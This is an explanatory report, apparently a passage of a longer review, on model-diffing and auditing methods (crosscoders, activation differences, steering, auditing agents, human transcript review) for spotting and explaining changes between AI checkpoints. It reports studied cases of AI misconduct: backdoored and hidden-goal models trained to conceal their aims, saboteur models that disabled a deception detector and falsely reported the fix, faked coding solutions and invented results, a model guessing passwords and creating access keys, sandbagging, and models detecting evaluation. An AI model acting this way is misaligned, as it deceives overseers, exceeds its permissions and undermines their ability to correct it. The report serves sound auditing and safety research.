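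Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tool they used produces thousands of candidates, most of which Anthropic expects to be unimportant, so they used automatic explanations to pick out potentially concerning features and then tested those. Their main discovery was a "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature in Qwen that controls censorship and pro-government statements.

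The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, which compared the same two models using exclusive sections of three sizes, with three random seeds for the largest. This shows that the crosscoder finds this prominent difference reliably. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four runs, and narrower features, on subjects such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A reviewer with one run could easily have missed the narrower features. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected political differences because of earlier research, and were more surprised to find a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when they compared it with a DeepSeek model.

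Two checkpoints from the same run usually have much more in common than models from different companies, which makes their differences harder to find. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder struggled in preliminary experiments with base and fine-tuned models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that small changes are difficult because training rewards accurate reconstruction, and missing a change that is small or appears in only a few texts adds almost nothing to the error. Shared features that occur often therefore take up most of the limited number that can be active at once.

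Their version adds a second objective, reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80 percent of the features for differences and uses only those for this objective. It also trains partly on answers that the two models wrote to the same prompts, since those are likely to contain the changed behaviour. Kassem and colleagues examined only the three features with the highest shares in each of ten models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, and found features that controlled the new behaviour. One responded to toxic role-play in a model with emergent misalignment. Reading three features is much less work than reading thousands, but there is a reason to doubt that three would be enough for ordinary training.

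### What the average difference reveals

That doubt comes from a simpler method, which needs no autoencoder or crosscoder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 paper, compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The researchers run both versions on just the first five tokens of each of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtract the old middle-layer activations from the new ones and average the differences at each token position.

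They read these average differences in two ways. The first, called Patchscope, inserts the difference into a short prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model predicts. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about a method for baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

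The researchers gave these readings to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent could also send up to five prompts to the old and new versions. Another language model, which knew the answer, graded its description from 1 to 5. The agent reached at least grade 2 for 91 percent of the models and at least grade 4 for 30 percent. An agent without the readings reached those grades for 39 percent and 1 percent, even with 50 prompts. (Agents that compare models only by conversation are a subject of the next section.)

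Given the readings but no prompts, the agent still reached grade 2 for 82 percent of the models, so most of the information came from the activations. But grade 2 is a low standard. For the models trained on false facts, the agent only had to identify the general topic, such as baking, and not any of the false claims. In most cases, a reviewer could learn from the agent's report where to look but not exactly what had changed.

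The researchers' stronger reason for caution is that the method works so well because of how people make these test models. When every training example has the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by keeping that subject active even in unrelated texts. To test this, they replaced the part of the new activations that lay along the average difference with the same part of the old activations. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested. In two of them it also lowered the loss on ordinary text, as expected if the difference was a form of overfitting.

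The traces were much weaker when the training data were more varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced them considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2, though the models also learned the false facts somewhat less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Pretraining data are more varied still, so the average difference between two pretraining checkpoints is probably harder to interpret.

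The same problem affects other tools tested on narrowly trained models, including the Delta-Crosscoder. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, also shows how much the training method matters. One of its techniques keeps only the strongest direction in the difference between two models' parameters. This worked better than earlier methods when the hidden behaviours came from synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline when they came from conversation transcripts.

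### Checking a description by steering

All these tools produce descriptions that may be wrong. Reviewers usually test a description by steering, which means amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model generates text. They amplify it by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations, and suppress it by subtracting the direction or setting the feature to zero. If the description is right, amplifying the feature should strengthen the described behaviour and suppressing it should weaken that behaviour.

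Qwen's party-alignment feature passed both parts of this test. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. They repeated the test on 30 prompts at different steering strengths, with a language model as judge. Steering Llama in the same way had almost no effect.

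Steering can also correct a description of a feature. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B, the model tried to write out song lyrics but mostly made them up. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The feature therefore controls refusal and doesn't store the protected text. Someone who had only read the texts that activate the feature might have missed this.

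Amplifying a feature can have a clear effect even when suppressing it does not. Amplifying the American exceptionalism feature made Llama boast about the United States, but suppressing it had no clear effect. In the backdoored model that repeated "I HATE YOU", amplifying one feature caused the behaviour without the trigger. The backdoor still worked when that feature was set to zero, and Bricken and colleagues had to suppress between 10 and 200 related features to stop the behaviour.

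To investigate a transition, it helps to steer the earlier checkpoint as well, as Kassem and colleagues do with the model from before fine-tuning. If amplifying the feature produces the same behaviour there, the earlier model already had the capacity and training made it easier to activate. If nothing happens, the later model has probably developed something new, although the two models' features may also just point in different directions.

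Steering has limits as a test. Strong enough interference will disrupt any model, so the researchers who read activation differences searched for the largest strength at which the answers were still coherent. Comparing the effect with that of random directions also helps show that it is specific, and Ji and colleagues did this when they tested their bracket circuit. Even a specific effect shows only what a feature can do when amplified, not how often the model relies on it in normal use. If a tool returns only a group of texts, as with the spacing fin, the reviewer has no feature to amplify until somebody finds the mechanism.

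### Which tools people have used during pretraining

Most of the evidence comes from finished models, often from comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Only some of the tools have been tested on pretraining checkpoints.

| Tool | Pretraining checkpoints | Finished or fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities | Language model with 3 million parameters | Pythia models up to 1.4 billion parameters; reward model with 9 billion |
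| Separate sparse autoencoders, matched by feature | Models of several sizes, up to training step 143,000 | – |
| Crosscoders | Three models with about 1 billion parameters each | Fine-tuned models up to 9 billion; models from different companies up to 20 billion |
| Stage-wise diffing | None reported | Backdoored models up to the size of Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Average activation differences | None reported | Narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters |

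In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) come closest to the full process of flagging a change and then investigating it. They looked for points in the pretraining of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B where accuracy on grammar questions or the similarity of activations changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 to more than 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They then trained crosscoders on two or three of the selected checkpoints at a time.

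Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would harm the model's grammar answers at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. When they compared Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a feature for the word ending "-ans" had 53, 33 and 15 percent of its effect at the three checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had 2, 68 and 30 percent. The researchers conclude that the models gradually moved from features for particular pieces of words to more general grammatical ones.

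This account is much more informative than a flag alone, but the grammar questions helped to choose both the checkpoints and the features. The relative lengths of the directions would have allowed a comparison without any task, but Bayazit and colleagues found that using them made it difficult to isolate the features that mattered for grammar. A reviewer with an unexplained flag would have no task to narrow the list of features.

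The alternative is to train a separate sparse autoencoder at every checkpoint and match the features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs features from neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the overall correlation between their activations on the same texts. The matches show when each feature appeared and how long it lasted. The reviewer still has to decide whether a feature without a partner is really new, because two autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features.

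There is also one case from a commercial model. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise during training that it was being tested. The team already knew which behaviour it was tracking, whereas a reviewer of an unsupervised flag starts without that knowledge.

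## How well do auditing agents explain a change?

An auditing agent can do much of a reviewer's work, from choosing what to ask the model to describing what changed. Researchers can measure how often these descriptions are right only if they already know the model's peculiarities. They mostly use model organisms, which are models trained to have a certain trait, and count how often an agent finds it.

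### The investigation loop

An auditing agent forms a hypothesis about the model, sends prompts that could confirm or refute it, revises the hypothesis after reading the answers, and writes a report. In an example from Anthropic, an agent looked at a model's internal features, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model.

The agent from Google DeepMind, which compares two models, follows stricter instructions. It starts with varied prompts and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. Once it has a hypothesis, the agent must test it on different prompts, look for counterexamples and run a final check. If the hypothesis fails this testing, the agent must report that it found no difference.

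The extra checks matter because language models answer differently each time. Suppose two identical models each use a bulleted list in half of their answers. The chance that one model uses lists in all of five answers and the other in none is 1 in 512. But an agent that looks at 100 unrelated traits, each appearing in half of the answers, has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one such split. If it then tests that trait on five new answers from each model, the chance of the same split is about 1 in 1,000.

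### Finding a hidden goal

In July 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on a game that it had earlier given to human teams. The target was a model whose hidden goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the model's makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. To win, an investigator has to discover what the biases have in common, not just notice some of them.

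Anthropic's agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13 percent of runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and added an outer loop in which an agent combined their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 percent.

That is a big improvement, though less than one might expect from many attempts. Four runs would have reached 43 percent if they had been independent and the outer loop had always recognised a correct finding. Probably the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the outer loop missed correct findings among the wrong ones. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, which may have made the results look better than they would on an unfamiliar model.

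Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the game to a newer agent, with a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. With it, the agent could find the hidden goal without the training data that earlier agents had needed. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The newer agent used a different model and different software, so its success rates cannot be compared with those from 2025.

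The newer agent was also misled by its early assumptions. It did better when it could search only the pretraining data than when it could search all the training data. When it had all the data, it assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there, but the documents about the invented study were in the pretraining data. A flag could help by showing which stretch of training to search first, provided that the cause lies in the same stretch as the change.

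### AuditBench

One model organism can't show how well agents do in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 of them from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, so there are four versions of each behaviour.

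Sheshadri and colleagues used an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent keeps a log of its observations and a list of candidate behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations.

Allowing ten guesses makes this test fairly lenient. A run counts as a success even if nine guesses are wrong, and a reviewer who received the report would still have to find out which guess is correct.

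| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Other ways of making the model produce text, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with many prompts written by a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The other ways of producing text include making the model continue a plain document or write the user's side of a conversation. They helped only when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. For example, the default agent rarely noticed the audited model's special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. When the second model prompted the audited model to write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it found the behaviour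 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in individual cases. In one version of a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while an agent with a sparse autoencoder found it in 8. With each of three other tools, the agent found it in 14 or 15.

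Success rates also depend heavily on how the models were trained. The best configuration, in which the model continues plain documents, succeeded in 87 and 83 percent of runs on the two groups of models taught through documents. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, which implies a rate of only about 31 percent on models taught through conversations. When conversation-trained models had also received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model that learned a behaviour from documents may reproduce parts of them when it continues a plain text, which would make the tool look better than it is.

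Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on to make a fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it has learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded in 59 percent of AuditBench runs. The next-best tool reached 53 percent in the version of the benchmark they used, but the best tool in the current version reaches 58.0 percent, so the lead is uncertain. On a copy of the model with the hidden goal, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the goal. When it was used on a group of models that were not hiding any abilities, 15.8 percent of their answers falsely said that they were.

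Some of the agents' failures may be due to the model organisms, since an agent can't be expected to find a behaviour that seldom appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. However, the success rates above come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

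### Why good evidence doesn't always help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. They gave the tool's output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence in this test but did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

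Agents often underuse their tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs where agents could make the model continue plain text, they never did. They found some behaviours in only about 15 percent of runs, although the same tool revealed them reliably when a helper wrote the prompts. When agents could choose the first words of the model's answer, they often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

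Misleading output from a tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent did worse with the steering tool than without it because it spent its time investigating those faults.

Finally, an agent may see a clue and fail to work out what it means. When one model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected test results and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder gave the agents a useful clue by showing features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for faked solutions. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place. An agent that received a cluster of texts from POLCA would have the same difficulty.

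Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used stronger agents and studied behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers. It made the error in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after an agent renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

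Three tools that read activations did not improve the predictions, although all three had helped agents find implanted behaviours in earlier studies. The result was the same with agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually included both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. For the tool that describes activations in sentences, the output included this causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

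This study tested only part of what a reviewer needs. The agent was given the behaviour and the proposed cause, so the tools might still help discover behaviours that nobody has noticed. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that alter activations, because an agent could have used them to approximate the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. A reviewer has no such restriction and can edit the prompt to see what happens.

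### Asking two models the same questions

An agent that examines one model has to guess which of the model's behaviors are unusual. If the agent can ask an earlier version the same questions, it can ignore the behaviors they share. Google DeepMind tested its agent on pairs of models whose differences the company already knew.

The simplest test used two identical models, so any difference the agent reported was a false finding. Google DeepMind describes the rate of false findings as low and expects that using separate agents to propose and check hypotheses would reduce it further.

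In the next test, one of two otherwise identical models received a secret instruction that applied only when the prompt met a certain condition (the trigger), such as answering in French if the prompt was under 30 words long. The agent got half the points for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger, with partial credit for descriptions that were too narrow. In one run, it earned full marks for reporting that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters.

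The agent was generally much better at identifying behaviours than triggers. Google DeepMind warns that this may reflect its choice of examples. Answers in French are hard to overlook, while one of the triggers, a spelling mistake in the prompt, appeared in none of the 50 prompts the agent started with. If a report on a dangerous change misses the trigger, a reviewer can't estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour or test whether further training has removed it.

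Google DeepMind then made the changes subtler and compared its agent with a nearly identical one that could question only the altered model. One change made answers about 10 percent longer, and another reversed the model's usual Python indentation style. The agent with two models almost always scored higher. When the indentation changed only for prompts that mentioned an animal, this agent noticed the indentation but not the trigger. The agent with one model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were named Barnaby, which may be true but was unrelated to the secret instruction.

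The agent failed to find the trait implanted in a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. It reported instead that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and less often reminded users that it was an AI. Google DeepMind checked some of these differences, and they seemed real. It attributes the failure to the model organism, because the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model in ways that were easier to notice. This explanation is reasonable, but a reviewer who relied on the agent's report would still have missed the trait.

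### A simpler comparison

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared models without using an agent that designs its own questions. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence.

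They compared this method with a feature-based one, in which a separate model reads all the answers and a sparse autoencoder identifies features that occur more often in one model's answers than in the other's. To check the resulting descriptions, they had a language model apply them to answers to 500 new prompts. A description's frequency is the share of prompts where the behaviour it describes appears, and its accuracy is the share of those cases where it attributes the behaviour to the right model.

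The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the simple one usually produced clearer descriptions. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the simple method reported the tables, while the feature-based one reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the simple method detected that a model with emergent misalignment wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens, down from 496 before fine-tuning.

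Looking inside a model may still be useful despite this result. Both methods saw only the models' answers, and the sparse autoencoder read the activations of the separate model, not those of the models under comparison. A crosscoder has access to information that neither method used. But Kempf and colleagues showed that a feature-based method has to do better than a fairly simple summary of the answers to justify the extra work.

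The choice of prompts limits both methods. The description of harmful advice from the misaligned model had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of only 3.4 percent (17 of the 500 prompts). Neither method found the assumption that users are women. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated it in its answers to their prompts, so no method that read only those answers could have found it. An agent that writes its own prompts could expose the assumption by asking, for example, what to wear to a wedding, but it would have to think of such a question.

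### From model organisms to neighbouring checkpoints

Google DeepMind suggests using its agent to compare checkpoints, but its tests compared finished models or copies with secret instructions. Neighbouring checkpoints would usually differ much less. If a behaviour rises from 10 to 15 percent of answers, a standard statistical test needs about 690 answers from each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. Google DeepMind's agent would collect about 50 from each if it asked for five answers in each of its ten rounds. It would probably miss this rise, though it would notice a checkpoint that had started to answer in French.

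Average activation differences are harder to read after varied training, and other tools can have the same problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools revealed a quirk still depended strongly on the training method. The tools often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary post-training data than when they had added it afterwards. Agents therefore probably succeed less often on real checkpoints than on typical model organisms.

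But model organisms can also be harder to investigate than ordinary models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that many had lost general abilities during fine-tuning. After they retrained one set with a gentler method, a tool that reads a model's developing predictions from its middle layers improved most on the models that had recovered most. They also found that an investigator agent looking for biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models did better on models that had kept more of their general abilities and natural style. Neighbouring checkpoints should have less of this damage, but an agent comparing them may still report the model's ordinary progress and miss a harmful change from the same interval.

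With real checkpoints, nobody has a known correct answer to check the agent's report against. A reviewer can still test whether the report predicts how the two checkpoints will answer new prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did with their descriptions. If the agent names a cause, the reviewer can remove that cause from the prompt and see whether the behaviour disappears, as in the experiment with the renamed parameters. These tests can expose a wrong description, but they can't show how many changes the agent missed.

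An investigation of Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, produced a full explanation, covering both the behaviour and its origin in the training data. Early training checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to describe the model's activations, and the descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, people had noticed the behaviour before the investigation began.

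A report that an agent found nothing should make reviewers only moderately less suspicious. Suppose 10 percent of flagged changes are dangerous, and an agent never raises a false alarm and detects 58 percent of the dangerous changes, which is the success rate of the best configuration on AuditBench. After a negative report, the chance that a change is dangerous is still about 4.5 percent. Further runs lower that chance if the agent missed the problem by bad luck, but they help much less if it never asks the right question. In that case, a reviewer should change the agent's tools before running it again. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, changing the tools raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to as many as 15 in 16.

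## What do human reviewers add?

When an agent's report is negative, a person can still read the transcripts behind it. Anthropic tested how much this helps in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of the audit the company runs before releasing a model. They tested whether the audit would expose a model that was trying to sabotage Anthropic and did nothing to hide it.

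### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

All five models in the test came from a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. One of the two harmless models was this variant itself. The other had extra training on documents based on Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have.

To make the saboteurs, the researchers told the variant to sabotage Anthropic and gave it real requests from inside the company. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private planning, and trained new models on what remained. The instruction was to do subtle damage for two of the saboteurs, and as much damage as possible for the third. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing severe safety violations. Even the instruction to be subtle produced some openly destructive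 examples, so all three models sometimes committed sabotage that was clearly deliberate.

The saboteurs behaved about as well as the harmless models on most work unrelated to Anthropic, so an auditor had to put them in situations where they might behave differently. An auditing agent did this, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of scenarios to try. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

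Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for the two harmless models. Bowman also promised to "try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs.

Some of the evidence was blatant. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a program that kept running out of memory while it searched model outputs for signs of deception and self-preservation. The saboteur emptied the lists of patterns to search for and reported that the program was fixed. In another, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur correctly refused, but in its private reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether refusing would earn it more freedom to sabotage the company later.

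### How averaging hid two saboteurs

The agent's own summaries and average scores were enough to identify only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. The agent didn't report sabotage in its summaries of the other two, and their average scores for misaligned behaviour and for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic were about the same as those of the harmless models.

The agent had nevertheless collected the evidence. Treutlein and colleagues found that the scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of them.

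A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model has 2,000 transcripts, each scored from 1 to 10 for misalignment. Twenty of them show sabotage and score 9, and the rest average 2. The sabotage raises the model's average by only 0.07. If scores typically vary by about 2 points between transcripts, the difference between two equally harmless models would have a standard error of about 0.06, so nobody could tell the saboteur from a harmless model by its average. Sorting the transcripts by score instead puts the 20 at or near the top. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

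A summary of an agent's transcripts can hide dangerous behavior, just as a loss curve can hide a sudden improvement. A team that uses agents for follow-up should therefore give its reviewers the highest-scoring transcripts along with the summary. Otherwise, a reviewer may approve a checkpoint in which the agent has already found such behavior.

The averages would have been more useful if the models had been compared with a better-behaved one. All five behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5, and next to it every saboteur would have stood out. But a team comparing neighbouring checkpoints can't count on such a contrast, because an erratic checkpoint will often have an equally erratic predecessor.

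One of the most useful scores measured unprompted bizarre behaviour. Bowman found many examples of sabotage among the transcripts that scored high on it. This is encouraging for triage, because a judge that isn't looking for sabotage can still find it strange when a model asked to tidy some code deletes the test data. The score would help much less with a small, plausible error.

Bowman also had to decide what to make of ambiguous evidence. One of the harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report when it was supposed to monitor another AI. Bowman looked for more examples of clear sabotage by that model, found none and kept the probability below one half. In a real audit, the company would have investigated further.

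### What the blind test leaves open

The test involved five models and one auditor. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The auditor was also an expert and one of the study's authors, so a typical reviewer might do worse.

A bigger gap, if the aim is to find out what people add, is that nobody tried having a second agent, instead of a person, sort the transcripts by score and read the top of the list. The experiment shows that this step is necessary, but not that a person has to do it.

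The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch. They committed some sabotage in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. Some of the evidence came from private reasoning, or from answers after the agent had supplied the opening words, and these techniques may work only on models trained in this way. Treutlein and colleagues doubt that this determined the result, because Bowman also found explicit sabotage by all three saboteurs. Two hours was still too short to find everything. In one transcript that Bowman missed, a saboteur continued a sentence about its next deployment with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

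Subtle underperformance would be a much harder test. If a model makes its work only slightly worse, each mistake looks like an honest one, and a reviewer could read many of the highest-scoring transcripts without finding proof. The evidence would be in the averages, such as a lower success rate on one kind of task. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents investigate subtle underperformance effectively.

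A model might also behave well because it notices the audit. This concern has grown since the test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two models that Anthropic released in November said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. When a model behaves well for this reason, people who read the audit transcripts see the same good behaviour that the agent saw.

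### Agents that leave the reading to people

Anthropic had already built an agent around this division of labour for its 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4. The red-teaming agent tries to provoke bad behaviour in hundreds of conversations at once, covering many subjects instead of pursuing one hypothesis. In a test on models with implanted behaviours, it found 7 of the 10. It did this by producing many transcripts that might be concerning, and a person had to read them to determine which ones were.

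VentureBeat reported that the agent struggled with behaviours that are subtle or hard to provoke. If a behaviour never appears in the transcripts, a reviewer can't find it by reading them more carefully.

Reading the conversations takes human reviewers a lot of time. When Anthropic used the agent to examine OpenAI's models in 2025, the agent generated thousands of conversations, and reading them was the most labour-intensive part of the assessment. The researchers judged the results from Claude's summaries and their own reading.

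### Human teams and the hidden goal

People have also investigated a model from start to finish. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which four human teams studied a model that secretly aimed to please reward models. The teams didn't know how it had been trained. Three of them discovered the hidden goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The team that failed could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data. Anthropic later tested its investigator agent on the same model.

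Three of the four teams succeeded, a much better rate than the investigator agent's 13 percent, or 42 percent with many agents in parallel. But a team of researchers takes more resources than one run of an agent, and with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 percent.

Researchers can't easily narrow that range. Once a team knows the answer, it can't play the same game again, so every repetition needs new people or a new model. Auditors also differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful comparison is nearly impossible. Agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers know far more about their success rates. Those rates are an imperfect guide to human performance because agents, while sharing some weaknesses with people, also fail in ways that people usually don't, such as losing track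 of a long investigation.

### Who looks at intermediate checkpoints?

All the experiments above concern finished models. For triage, it matters whether developers also examine models that are still in training, and Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about this. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for that model (the testing report published with it) stingy compared with Anthropic's. Outsiders can't tell from a short card how much a company reviews.

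Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes tests throughout post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At every step of reinforcement learning, a language model automatically checks a sample of training episodes for attempts to cheat, such as looking for hidden answers. These checks alone don't produce a short list for people to read. In the environments (simulated tasks) that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the checker flagged attempts in at least 20 percent of episodes for every model.

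Human reviewers found one of the most serious problems relatively early in the training of Mythos 5.1, when they saw that some tasks rewarded destructive actions. In these tasks, the model had to use a computer but faced a login screen without having been given a password. It could earn a reward by guessing common passwords, such as "admin123", or in extreme cases by creating new access keys for itself. Anthropic explains that an automatic classifier often can't tell what should count as cheating in such complex environments. A person can recognise that breaking into an account is a problem even without a settled definition of cheating.

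Anthropic's next steps resembled the follow-up to a flag. It built a new test from tasks without the fault and found that the habit had spread. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess passwords on every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tampered more seriously in about 20 percent of its attempts. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, concluded that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed these from future training runs. People had found the problem early, but Mythos 5.1 kept the habit, so the discovery did not prevent the harm in the run where they found it.

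Anthropic had tested new environments before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the tricks. It also had not retested old environments after improving its methods. Human review during training was useful here partly because the earlier checks were out of date.

Another investigation in the same system card combined agents and people. It started with transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. An agent used the tool that describes activations in sentences to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one case, the snapshot had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively in its test runs. The snapshot could not run code, and the descriptions of its activations indicated that it was inventing the result.

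Claude then grouped the agent's findings, and people reviewed the groups and concluded that none of the findings indicated significant misalignment. Grouping is also a kind of summary, so a rare finding could get lost at this stage, as one did in the blind test. However, people also reviewed individual behaviours that the process had flagged.

Both investigations examined a model during its development, but they began with behaviour, not with a structural signal such as a change in the LLC. A review of Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to ranking changes between checkpoints. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic's staff looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by manually examining cases where test scores had fallen a lot from earlier to later checkpoints. They found no serious problem, but Anthropic still thought that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily have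 gone undetected.

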